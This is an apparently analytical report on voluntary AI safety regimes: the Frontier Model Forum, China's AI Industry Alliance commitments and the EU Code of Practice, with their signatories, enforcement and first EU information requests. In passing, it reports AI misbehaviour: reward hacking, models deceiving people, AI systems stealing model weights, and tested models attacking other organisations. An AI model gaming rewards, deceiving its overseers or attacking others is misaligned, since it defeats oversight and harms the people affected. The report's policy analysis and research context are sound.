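Joining the Alliance is not a substitute for joining the Forum, and companies can belong to both, as Microsoft does. The Alliance's founding members include Capital One and DoorDash, which are not frontier developers. The Alliance is mainly about tools for defending systems, whereas the Forum's rules concern what a developer does before it releases a powerful model. The Alliance also wants regulators to support open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities", as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports. Axios suggests that a company's business model can help predict its position on open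 weights, and the list of founding members mostly fits. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models they keep closed.

### Whether members can police themselves

The obvious criticism of the Forum is that the companies it might need to criticise, such as OpenAI, fund it and run it. Its annual report lists a board of six, one from each member company, with no independent directors. At least four of the six work in policy or public affairs.

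There is little sign that the Forum has tried. In September 2026, its news list had 13 items going back to its launch, and no title mentioned a member breaking a promise. The newest item was from February, so the list had nothing on the attack on Hugging Face. Members may have discussed the attack privately, but Hugging Face was not a member and, under the original terms of the information-sharing agreement, could not have received a warning through it.

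The Forum describes its work as identifying good practice, advancing the science and helping companies, governments and others share information, and it doesn't claim to be a regulator. In a May 2026 brief, it distinguished voluntary information sharing, which can be informal, from incident reporting, which is a formal notification. Judged by those aims, its lack of punishments is not a failure, and companies probably share more openly with a body that cannot punish them. The lack of punishments is a bigger problem for anyone who treats membership as evidence that a company behaves well. Membership shows only that a company met the admission rules when it joined, because the published criteria don't provide for any later check.

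The Forum also has a policy against lobbying, but information can be hard to separate from advocacy. Meserole told Congress that he would not advocate specific policy measures, but in the same testimony he recommended that policymakers strengthen existing information-sharing channels, including the Forum's, rather than create entirely new ones.

Three of the four founders, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, now want a body that does more than the Forum. *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported on 15 September that OpenAI had confirmed the project. The new body would be modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), it would set standards for pre-release testing and incident reporting,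 and certify outside auditors. The companies hope to launch it by early 2027.

李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, reports that a person who had worked with the Forum said such organisations may not solve the problem of governing AI, and that companies and policymakers sometimes create them to answer outside concern about risk. Others fear that the new authority could make it harder for competitors, especially open-model developers, to help set the standards. Its founders would also have to give it powers that the Forum lacks, and as of late September they had not said how it would enforce anything.

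## The safety commitments of China's AI Industry Alliance

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments of China's AI Industry Alliance. Of these three, only Zhipu has also signed the Seoul commitments, and none is listed as a signatory of the EU Code. The Chinese text resembles the Seoul one on safety teams, testing and transparency, but it sets no thresholds for severe risks and includes no promise to stop developing or deploying a model if its risks are too high. A state research academy runs the scheme, so a Chinese developer may find its invitation harder to refuse than one from a foreign government.

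### An industry body close to a ministry

The Alliance dates from 2017 and had 1,439 member organisations in February 2026, according to SESEC (2026), a project that follows Chinese standard-setting for European organisations. Many members have little to do with training models, and the working groups it created in 2025 include one on agriculture and one on smart ports.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology guides the Alliance, according to Singer's *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025). The ministry also oversees the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank that tests AI models and helps to write national standards. CAICT is the Alliance's secretariat, and its president, Yu Xiaohui, is the Alliance's secretary-general, according to the announcement of a later version of the commitments,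 CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). A former vice-minister chairs the Alliance's strategic committee.

Companies in the Alliance have less control over it than the Frontier Model Forum's members have over the Forum. A ministry official set priorities for the Alliance, which is supposed to represent the industry, when he told its February 2026 meeting to strengthen industry self-regulation.

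### The six commitments

The table lists the promises in the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) beside the closest parts of the Seoul text.

| Commitment | What the company promises | Closest Seoul counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| I. Safety teams | Name a leader responsible for safety, set up a specialist team, set "risk baselines", manage risk throughout a model's life and take precautions with open-source releases | Paragraphs I and VI, on assessing risks and assigning responsibility |
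| II. Testing | Have experts attack the model to find flaws (red-teaming) before each release or update | Paragraph I, on assessing risks before release |
| III. Data | Guard training data against tampering; encrypt users' and business data and control access to them | None in the eight paragraphs |
| IV. Infrastructure | Monitor the software and hardware, run regular test attacks on them and plan for incidents | Only the best practices on security |
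| V. Transparency | Disclose safety measures, and explain a model's abilities, limits and risks | Paragraph VII, on publication |
| VI. Research | Study the risks of AI agents and of robots and other embodied AI, share the findings, and build AI for social problems | Only the best practices on research |

Commitment I is more specific than anything in the Seoul paragraphs in one respect, because it covers open-source releases. That matters a great deal for companies like DeepSeek and Zhipu, whose main models anyone can download. But it requires only "appropriate" measures, and each company decides what those are.

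The risk baseline is the text's closest equivalent to a Seoul threshold, but it need not concern severe risks. It could be almost any minimum standard, such as the share of harmful requests that a chatbot has to refuse. The English version says that baselines should be "realistic", while the Chinese wording in the 2025 version is closer to "suited to actual needs". The signatories promise no particular response if a model falls short of the baseline.

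Commitment II is stricter than necessary on timing, since it covers updates as well as new models, but much weaker on what to test for. Companies should prioritize testing a model's general reasoning and its performance in fields like industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. They don't have to test whether it would help someone develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. A developer could claim to have kept the commitment after checking that its chatbot gives sound medical advice, without ever checking whether it would help someone grow a pathogen.

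The transparency commitment has no deadline and doesn't require a safety framework. The companies also don't promise to explain how governments and other outsiders help assess their models. The Seoul commitments include that promise, and it caused Google a lot of trouble over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The biggest omission from the alliance's commitments is the Seoul promise to stop work on a model whose risks stay too high. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when the Chinese government was counting on AI for economic growth and wanted to show that its pandemic-era crackdown on technology companies was over. If so, the omission reflects the government's priorities at least as much as the companies' reluctance.

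### Does the text show convergence?

Singer nevertheless saw "a surprising consensus" between American and Chinese developers. Some of the wording is identical to the Seoul text, so the Chinese drafters probably borrowed from it. He also noted that China launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, so a domestic version of an international idea may be a step towards joining the international one. If so, more of the 17 companies could be expected to sign the Seoul commitments.

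MiniMax and 01.AI did so within a fortnight of his article, but the larger companies had not followed by June 2026.

China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) objects that searching for common ground can hide how differently the two sides use the word "safety". It argues that the Communist Party's political goals constrain what Chinese companies and scientists can do, and that parts of the state's approach are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* gives an example. When CAICT and Ant Group tested DeepSeek's R1 model, they found that 6% of its reasoning touched on sensitive categories and called this a new kind of "content security" risk. In China that term can include politically sensitive material as well as crime and abuse, so a safety team set up under Commitment I may spend some of its time on censorship.

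Despite this objection, the overlap with the Seoul commitments has some value, since red-teaming and data security are useful under any government. But the two texts overlap mostly on ordinary good practice, not on what was new in Seoul.

### Who signed

The English copy of the first list translates some company names literally, so DeepSeek appears as "DeepQuest" and MiniMax as "Xiyu". The table uses the companies' usual names.

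| Group | Companies |
|---|---|
| Large technology companies | Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, ByteDance (through its cloud business, Volcano Engine), Huawei, Tencent |
| Language-model start-ups | 01.AI, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Zhipu |
| Older AI companies | 4Paradigm, iFlytek, Megvii, SenseTime |
| State-owned telecoms companies | China Mobile, China Telecom (through its AI subsidiary) |
| Security software | 360 |
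| Later additions, listed by July 2025 | Honor, Qi An-Xin, Sangfor, Vivo, ZTE |

Five new signatories bring the total to 22, according to *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based company that works on AI safety. The five include two phone-makers and two cybersecurity companies, and none is best known for its general-purpose models. Others may have joined since July 2025.

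Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models), StepFun and Xiaomi all develop general-purpose models but are not among the 22 signatories. They could probably have signed, since the Alliance accepted five companies after the first round, but nothing public shows whether it approached them, so it would be unfair to call them hold-outs. Their absence is also weak evidence of their views. In July 2025 StepFun's co-founder Zhu Yibo signed the Shanghai Consensus, a statement by scientists and other experts that called for safety assurances from frontier developers and for global red lines. He signed in a personal capacity, which doesn't bind the company, but the statement goes further on red lines than anything the 22 companies accepted.

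Only Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, all start-ups, have signed both the Alliance's text and the Seoul commitments. None of the big technology companies or state-owned companies on the Chinese list has signed the Seoul commitments. Singer reports that the organisers approached Chinese companies before the summit, but he doesn't say which ones. Since Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the time, at least one other presumably declined or decided to wait, so some of the Chinese companies missing from the Seoul list may really be hold-outs.

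A start-up looking for customers and investors abroad has more to gain from a foreign government's endorsement than China Mobile does. That may explain the pattern, although Baidu and Alibaba have international ambitions too.

### How voluntary is it?

No law required the companies to sign, and no public evidence shows that officials threatened anyone. But the ministry behind the Alliance also helps govern the companies' industry, so refusing a request from its think tank could be awkward for them, whereas ignoring the British technology ministry would not be. The two state-owned telecoms companies had little independence in deciding whether to sign.

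Companies also had a reason to sign willingly. In 2019 and 2020, working groups led by CAICT officials made recommendations and drew up an earlier self-discipline pledge for the Alliance. Singer describes this work as the foundation for China's later regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company might therefore treat the 2024 commitments as an early draft of future law. By joining, it can learn what officials are likely to require and perhaps persuade them to require less.

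This makes a Chinese signature harder to interpret than an American one. When Meta signs one regime and refuses another, its choices show something about what it objects to. If DeepSeek signs a text that China's industry ministry supports, it may agree with the contents, want to stay on good terms with officials, or both. The text's omissions are also hard to interpret. Nobody in China is known to have asked DeepSeek for a promise to stop, so it has never had to decide whether to make one there.

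### What the companies disclosed

CAICT followed up quite quickly. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), it asked the signatories to send details by 15 March 2025 on matters such as the structure of their safety teams and the datasets they used for testing. It also encouraged them to share how they evaluated risk, citing OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as references. CAICT's staff evidently knew about Western safety frameworks, even though the commitments did not require signatories to have one.

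In July 2025, CAICT and the Alliance opened a website that lists the signatories and briefly summarizes 43 practices companies use to carry out the commitments. Concordia AI found the summaries fairly generic, with little detail about individual companies. An outsider can learn from them that red-teaming is common among the signatories, but not whether Baidu, for example, tested a given model before releasing it.

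Even so, the two governments behind the Seoul commitments never collected reports like these. The Chinese commitments are weaker, but an institution asks the signatories about them. CAICT may also know far more than it has published, in which case the disclosures are more useful to the Chinese government than to the public.

### The July 2025 framework

On 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, CAICT and several other institutions released a revised text, the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework. They issued it in the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of universities, state-backed laboratories and think tanks that presents itself as China's counterpart to the British AI Security Institute and similar bodies.

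The first five commitments stayed the same in substance. The sixth now includes a promise to assess how people might misuse AI systems in frontier fields and to prevent misuse in high-risk situations. It no longer mentions agents or embodied AI, and it doesn't define the frontier risks it refers to. Under a new seventh commitment, companies should cooperate internationally by joining global discussions on AI safety and sharing their experience of managing risk. It also includes public education and training to narrow the gap between people who can use AI well and people who can't.

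The emphasis on cooperation fits the network's purpose. Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that the government supported CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a part in global discussions, while its immediate priority at home was innovation and growth. In Chinese, the framework describes self-discipline as a key to winning the trust of "society", but the English version translates this as "the international community", which is a small sign of that interest in global discussions.

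The framework still has no thresholds and no promise to stop. The lack of thresholds is odd, because AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) reports that CnAISDA's founding document calls for "early warning thresholds" for systems that could pose catastrophic risks. Shanghai AI Lab, a member of the network, published a set at the same conference. Its Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, written with Concordia AI, has red lines and early-warning indicators for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models that deceive people. An accompanying report describes tests of 18 leading models against them. Chinese researchers therefore knew how to write thresholds in July 2025, and CAICT could have asked companies to adopt some, though the companies might not have agreed.

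### Did DeepSeek refuse to sign again?

AI Frontiers also wrote that some key companies, notably DeepSeek, were "conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments". If DeepSeek saw the new text and declined to sign it, that would be a significant retreat, because it had signed the first version only seven months earlier and the second says slightly more about severe risks.

According to the opposing account, companies had not been asked to sign anything. In this version, the July text set out work the Alliance planned to do, and DeepSeek and other large developers had only just reported on how they were carrying out the original commitments.

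The documents mostly support the second account. According to the framework's text, members of CnAISDA launched it, and CnAISDA's founding members do not include DeepSeek or any other company on the Alliance's list. The announcement names research institutions as participants in the release but does not list companies. It adds that CAICT will work with "signatory companies" to implement the framework through disclosure and testing. The 22 names that Concordia AI counted, including DeepSeek's, come from a website whose practices relate to the original six commitments.

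The framework consists of seven commitments, which its preamble describes as "our code of conduct", so it is a stretch to call it a work plan. It is unclear whether the 22 companies have accepted the new version or are still committed only to the old one. Without evidence that CAICT offered DeepSeek the text and DeepSeek declined, DeepSeek should not count as a hold-out from it.

### Tests, releases and grades up to late 2026

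CAICT has continued to test models from the companies that signed the commitments. ChinAI reports that CAICT released results for 15 models in July 2025: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated two of them high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". Publishing such ratings puts pressure on companies, and the Frontier Model Forum has never published similar ratings of its members. But the commitments do not oblige a company to act on a poor rating. In February 2026 the Alliance presented a second version of its safety benchmark, and SESEC reports that the Alliance's plans for the year included a national testing platform and stronger self-discipline.

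Foreign reviewers have been harsher. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave Zhipu and Alibaba's cloud business each a D- overall and DeepSeek an F. None of the three had published a safety framework, and all got an F for risk assessment. Of the three, only Zhipu answered the institute's survey. The reviewers described Zhipu's policy of leaving the most extreme risks to government guidance as "complete passivity".

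The institute looks for tests of dangerous capabilities and for published frameworks. A company can keep all six Chinese commitments without either, so these grades are not evidence that the companies broke their promises to the Alliance. DeepSeek may have a large safety team and a thorough red-teaming process that it has not described in public. The grades show how little outsiders can verify about these companies, even though they signed a commitment to transparency.

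Zhipu's handling of GLM-5.3 is the most interesting case of a signatory holding something back. The company announced the model in August 2026, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) compared its skills with those of American systems. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu delayed releasing the weights because of the cybersecurity risk. The company acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the model once the weights were public. It also offered to scan open-source software for bugs to help defenders.

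A delay like this is a good example of the "appropriate" precautions that Commitment I requires for open-source releases. It also resembles what Zhipu promised in Seoul. But Zhipu hasn't published a threshold, so outsiders can't tell how dangerous a model would have to be for the company to delay releasing the weights or withhold them permanently. We also can't tell whether either pledge influenced the decision, because a company worried about its reputation, or about its government's reaction to a major cyberattack, might have done the same without signing anything.

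Other developers have also been active, but there is less public evidence of their work. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) says that the new unit has the same rank as the company's main AI and product divisions. Most of the work it describes is collecting, generating and cleaning training data, so the unit is a weaker response to the commitment on safety teams than its rank suggests. In October 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered DeepSeek's efforts to reduce reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing the task properly. It also reported that Moonshot was curbing the use of Kimi for cyberattacks. Moonshot was not on the Alliance's list in July 2025, so a Chinese developer can evidently take such precautions without having been an early signatory.

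Some of the people involved now support stronger measures than those in the Alliance's text. CAICT and employees of several signatories, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and Tencent, contributed to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, "with capability thresholds set in advance", and keeping the option of shutting a system down. It also calls for a way to check whether companies carry out their safety commitments and to compare them over time. The report states that it does not represent the positions of contributors' institutions, so none of these companies has promised to follow its recommendations.

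## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

Signing the EU Code of Practice is one way for a developer to show that it complies with the AI Act. A developer that declines is still bound by the Act and must show compliance another way. Companies therefore have a stronger practical reason to sign the Code than to join the other three regimes, and a signature is weaker evidence of what they think about safety. In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 signatories, plus xAI, which signed only one of the three chapters. The signatories include Mistral and most of the leading American developers, but not Meta, Nvidia, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Zhipu.

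### A voluntary code under a binding law

The AI Act puts two sets of duties on providers of general-purpose models. Article 53 requires all of them to document their models, give information to companies that build products on those models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, who must address dangers such as chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

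The two articles are fairly general. For example, Article 53 requires a provider to have a copyright policy but doesn't specify how its web crawlers should behave. The Code supplies that kind of detail. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Code creates no binding obligations and serves as guidance on duties that providers already have. A signatory that misses a commitment has therefore not automatically broken the law, but it has lost its easiest way to prove compliance and would need to show the AI Office what it did instead.

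Article 53(4) of the Act lets providers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains, until European technical standards replace it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, those standards are not expected before August 2027.

The Act also allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025. Developers that disliked the drafts therefore couldn't count on escaping detailed rules by helping the process fail. The experts had aimed to publish the Code in May 2025 but finished on 10 July, after three drafts. On 1 August, one day before the duties took effect, the Commission confirmed the Code as an official compliance tool (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*).

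### The three chapters

The final text has 12 commitments, ten of them in the chapter that concerns the fewest companies.

| Chapter | Part of the AI Act | Providers it concerns | Commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Article 53(1)(a) and (b) | All, except for free open-source models without systemic risk | 1 |
| Copyright | Article 53(1)(c) | All | 1 |
| Safety and security | Article 55 | Those with systemic-risk models, roughly 5 to 15 companies | 10 |

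artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) goes through each commitment. Under the transparency chapter, a signatory fills in a standard form before it places a model on the EU market. The form covers the model's size and design, its intended uses, where its training data came from, and how much computing power and energy it needed. The signatory keeps the form up to date and stores it for at least ten years. The AI Office can ask for the information, and so can companies that build on the model, which should normally receive it within 14 days. Signatories don't have to publish the form, although the Code encourages them to, so the chapter does more for regulators and business customers than for the public.

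The copyright chapter deals mainly with how companies collect training data. A signatory's crawlers may take only lawfully accessible content, so they may not bypass paywalls. They must obey robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner states what crawlers may visit, and avoid sites that European authorities have identified as persistent copyright infringers. The signatory must also try to stop its model from reproducing protected works and give copyright holders a way to complain. A signatory that does all this could still lose a copyright case, because the courts decide what copyright law requires. The chapter gives it more certainty only about meeting its duty under the AI Act to have a copyright policy.

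None of the code's chapters covers the remaining duty in Article 53, which is to publish a summary of training content. Every provider must publish this summary whether or not it signs the code, which became important when the Commission sent its first information requests.

### The ten safety commitments

| Commitment | What a signatory does |
|---|---|
| 1. Framework | Writes, applies and updates a safety framework, and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finalising it |
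| 2. Identifying risks | Lists possible systemic risks and describes scenarios in which they cause harm |
| 3. Analysing risks | Tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, and monitors the model after release |
| 4. Accepting risks | Sets measurable risk tiers and goes ahead only if the risks are acceptable |
| 5. Safety measures | Uses safeguards such as filtering, training the model to refuse requests, and releasing it in stages |
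| 6. Security measures | Protects the model from theft and unauthorised access |
| 7. Model report | Sends the AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards before release |
| 8. Responsibility | Assigns responsibility for risks, provides resources and protects whistleblowers |
| 9. Serious incidents | Reports them to regulators by set deadlines, for example within two days if they affect critical infrastructure |
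| 10. Records | Keeps records for at least ten years and publishes summaries where this is needed to reduce risk |

Much of this resembles the Seoul commitments. Commitment 4 is close to the Seoul promise to stop, because a signatory may continue developing or deploying a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must restrict the model, withdraw it or add safeguards, and then assess the risks again.

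As in Seoul, each company writes its own criteria, but the Code is stricter about what they contain. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above anything the company's models have reached. The company must also forecast when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached, and leave a safety margin in case its tests missed something. A developer could still choose tiers that are too lenient, but it would have to defend them to a regulator that has read the whole document.

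The biggest difference from Seoul is that a regulator can check the results. Outsiders had no model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro until about a month after its release. Under Commitment 7, a signatory must send its report to the AI Office before release, so a regulator would at least know about a gap in the testing in time to act on it.

The public would have gained less, because a signatory publishes only summaries of its framework and model reports, and only where they are needed to reduce risk. It could therefore satisfy the AI Office without publishing much for METR or the Future of Life Institute to compare. Mistral, for example, signed the Code but had published no safety framework by June 2026. If it has a model with systemic risk, it may have given the AI Office a framework that the public has not seen.

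The Code requires much more access and protection for outside testers than the Seoul text does. Signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable versions of their models, including ones with few safeguards, unless a model qualifies as similarly safe to one already assessed. They also agree not to retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith and publish what they find, usually within 30 business days.

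### What a company gains by signing

The European Commission states in its guidance on signing that it will focus its supervision of signatories on whether they adhere to the Code, so a company knows in advance what the AI Office will check. Under the guidance, if a company has not carried out every commitment immediately after signing, the AI Office will not necessarily consider it to have broken its commitments and will assume that it is acting in good faith.

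Bertuzzi reported in August 2025 that signatories were expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. Nobody knows yet how large any reduction in fines would be, because in October 2026 the Commission was still reviewing the answers to its first information requests.

A provider that doesn't sign must show by "other adequate means" that it complies, and report those measures to the AI Office. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with the Code's. So a company that rejects the Code may still have to go through it line by line and explain each difference. It should also expect more requests for information and for access to test its models, because the AI Office will know less about how the company works.

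A large developer with a compliance department can probably afford to design and defend its own method of showing compliance. For a small developer, adopting a method that the Commission has already approved is likely to be much cheaper.

Companies can also sign only part of the Code. The Commission confirmed this a week after the Code was published, according to *AI model providers told they can opt out* (Bertuzzi, 2025). A company that leaves out a chapter can't use that chapter to demonstrate compliance, but it keeps the benefit of the chapters it signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. A company without a systemic-risk model can also sign the safety and security chapter if it names the models it will apply the measures to.

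Developers may join or leave the Code at any time. A company could leave as soon as a commitment became burdensome, but it would still have its duties under the Act and would have to explain to the AI Office how it now intended to meet them. Leaving would also attract attention, especially shortly before the release of a powerful model.

The AI Office must review the Code at least every two years. If it updates the text, it will invite signatories to sign the new version, so companies that signed the 2025 Code have not agreed in advance to anything stricter.

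### Deadlines and fines

| Date | What changed or will change |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | The duties began to apply to newly released models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gained the power to enforce them |
| 2 August 2027 | Models released before August 2025 must comply too |

Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026) reports that the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% figure applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so one with a turnover of €50 billion could face a fine of up to €1.5 billion. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million could face a fine of up to €15 million, which is more than its annual revenue.

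Besides fining providers, the Commission can test a model itself, order the provider to correct problems and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU, according to a law firm's note on Mondaq. A company that earns a lot in Europe could easily lose more money from a restriction than from a fine.

The largest signatories joined in the summer of 2025, probably because they wanted to settle on a method of compliance while the AI Office was still working out what to expect from them. The Commission had also asked existing providers to sign before 1 August. Immediate fear of punishment can't explain their decision, because the Commission couldn't fine anybody until a year later.

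### Who has signed

The first list, published on 1 August 2025, had about 26 companies, according to Kroet (2025). The European Commission's page had 28 names on 17 April 2026, not counting xAI. The latest dated copy of the page, from 9 September 2026, had 21.

| Status | Companies |
|---|---|
| On both lists | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, plus Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, IBM, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER |
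| On the April list only | Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa, Virtuo Turing |
| On the September list only | AI Studio Delta |
| On both lists for one chapter | xAI |

The eight names were already missing from the European Commission's page on 1 August 2026, the day before enforcement began. The Commission has given no reason. The organisations may have withdrawn, or the AI Office may have removed them, perhaps because they didn't provide general-purpose models. Two of them, Accexible and AI Alignment Solutions, had been on the list since August 2025 (European Commission, 2025).

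The timing suggests that some signatories left because enforcement was approaching. Signing brought a small organisation some publicity and almost no burden while the AI Office had no powers. Once the office could demand documents, a company without a relevant model had little reason to stay on a list of companies that claimed to have one. This is a guess, but it fits the eight departures, which include no well-known model developer and no large signatory. The fall from 28 to 21 is therefore poor evidence that developers are losing interest in the Code.

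The list may also overstate what some companies accepted. According to *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi, 2025), Aleph Alpha, a German company that had moved away from building frontier models, told the AI Office in July 2025 that it would endorse only the transparency and copyright chapters. The Commission qualifies xAI's listing but not Aleph Alpha's. The most likely reason is that the safety chapter doesn't apply to Aleph Alpha, so the company endorsed every chapter relevant to it. If so, other smaller companies among the 21 may also have signed only those two chapters.

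Six of the twelve developers most relevant here have signed the full Code: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI has signed part of it, and Meta, Nvidia, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu have not signed. Their absence is easier to interpret than an absence from the Seoul list, because any current or potential future provider can sign the Code without an invitation by sending in a form.

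By that standard, all five are hold-outs. People in the EU can download open-weight models from each of them, and the Commission would presumably accept their signatures. But only Meta is known to have announced that it won't sign, arguing that the Code restricts innovation. The other four may object to the text or have decided their business in Europe doesn't justify the paperwork. A Chinese developer might also be reluctant to promise a foreign regulator unredacted safety documents and access to its models.

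Meta has signed a different EU code, on labelling AI-generated content, which is easy to confuse with this one. The labelling code has far more signatories, about 190 according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*, including retail and education organisations as well as AI developers.

Around half of them are small or recently established. Meta's signature there suggests that it objects to this particular Code rather than to EU codes in general.

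### The Signatory Taskforce

Membership of the Signatory Taskforce is optional, but most signatories have joined, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*. The members include OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, according to *AI model developers see EU launch task force* (Bertuzzi, 2026), and the group first met on 30 January 2026.

The Signatory Taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, covered the safety and copyright chapters (CADE, *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*). The most important topic was the marginal-risk clause in some companies' frameworks, which lets a company release a riskier model if competitors have already released comparably unsafe ones. According to Digital-Magazin, the AI Office told the taskforce that signatories could use such a clause only in exceptional circumstances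 and under strict requirements for evidence and procedure. A developer would have to document which competing model it was using for comparison.

This matters for the weakening of the Seoul promises because the Commission lists OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as signatories without qualification. If the AI Office holds to its position, these companies will find it harder to use a competitor's behaviour as an excuse in the EU than under their own policies.

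It is too early to say how much harder. The AI Office has not settled on a method for deciding whether a competing model is less safe, and it has not publicly rejected any developer's use of a clause. Developers can also still dispute what counts as exceptional.

The taskforce gives signatories a chance to influence such decisions before the AI Office applies them. Meta must comply with the same law without taking part in those discussions, which may be a greater disadvantage than the extra paperwork.

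### The first information requests

The Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026, when it sent requests for information to AI developers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while the note on Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because Mätzler is a lawyer who represents providers, and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the requests had gone out that week. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, which Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) places on the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

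One of the two sets of requests went to some developers of the most advanced models and concerned safety and security. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how these developers prevented people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored models after release. The Code's safety chapter covers all these subjects, so a signatory should have had most of the answers ready.

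The other set of requests concerned copyright and went to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that hadn't published the summary of their training content or hadn't answered its informal questions about copyright. Borak (2026) reports that the requests went to companies in the United States, Europe and Asia.

The Commission did not publish a list of recipients. But in an interview reported on 9 October, Virkkunen said that it had demanded information from several Chinese companies, and from OpenAI and Anthropic after both companies' models attacked other organisations during tests. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code, so signing does not exempt a company from these demands.

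Signing may still have made questions less likely. Virkkunen explained that the Commission didn't send the safety requests to every provider because it had already been in close dialogue with some. Signatories have more opportunities for such dialogue, through the taskforce and their reports to the AI Office. On copyright, the Commission gave missing summaries and unanswered questions as its reasons, neither of which depends on whether a provider signed.

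There were more than 30 recipients but only 22 listed signatories, including xAI, so at least nine recipients had not signed the Code. But dozens of companies that provide general-purpose models have not signed, and without the recipients' names we can't work out whether those companies were more likely than signatories to receive a request.

Mätzler's account suggests that the Code is becoming the standard against which the AI Office judges all providers, even those that ignored it. He thinks the requests show that the AI Office expected providers to have spent the year before enforcement preparing, either by signing the Code or by complying with its three chapters in another way. His firm represents providers, so it benefits commercially if they take the requests seriously, but his reading matches the Commission's advice about gap analyses.

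The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation. According to Euractiv, if a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine. Outsiders can also start the process, since a business that builds on another company's model can complain to the AI Office about the provider, and the office has opened a channel for whistleblowers. PauseAI had nowhere comparable to take its complaint about Google and the Seoul commitments.

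### Were American companies forced to sign?

When the Commission published the first list in August 2025, the US administration accused it of forcing American companies to sign, Bertuzzi reported. The Commission calls the Code "a voluntary tool", and its rules allow a company to refuse, sign only some chapters or withdraw later.

American companies' choices support the Commission on the narrow question of whether signing is voluntary. Meta refused to sign and xAI signed only one chapter, which neither could have done if signing were compulsory. Nvidia also did not sign.

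The administration has a better argument if it means that the Commission made refusing to sign unattractive. The Commission, which would later be able to fine companies, told them that non-signatories might face more requests for information and more tests of their models. A cautious company might well sign a text it disliked to avoid a bad start with its regulator. Still, there is an ordinary reason to treat the two groups differently, because the AI Office has less to ask about when a company uses a method the office already knows.

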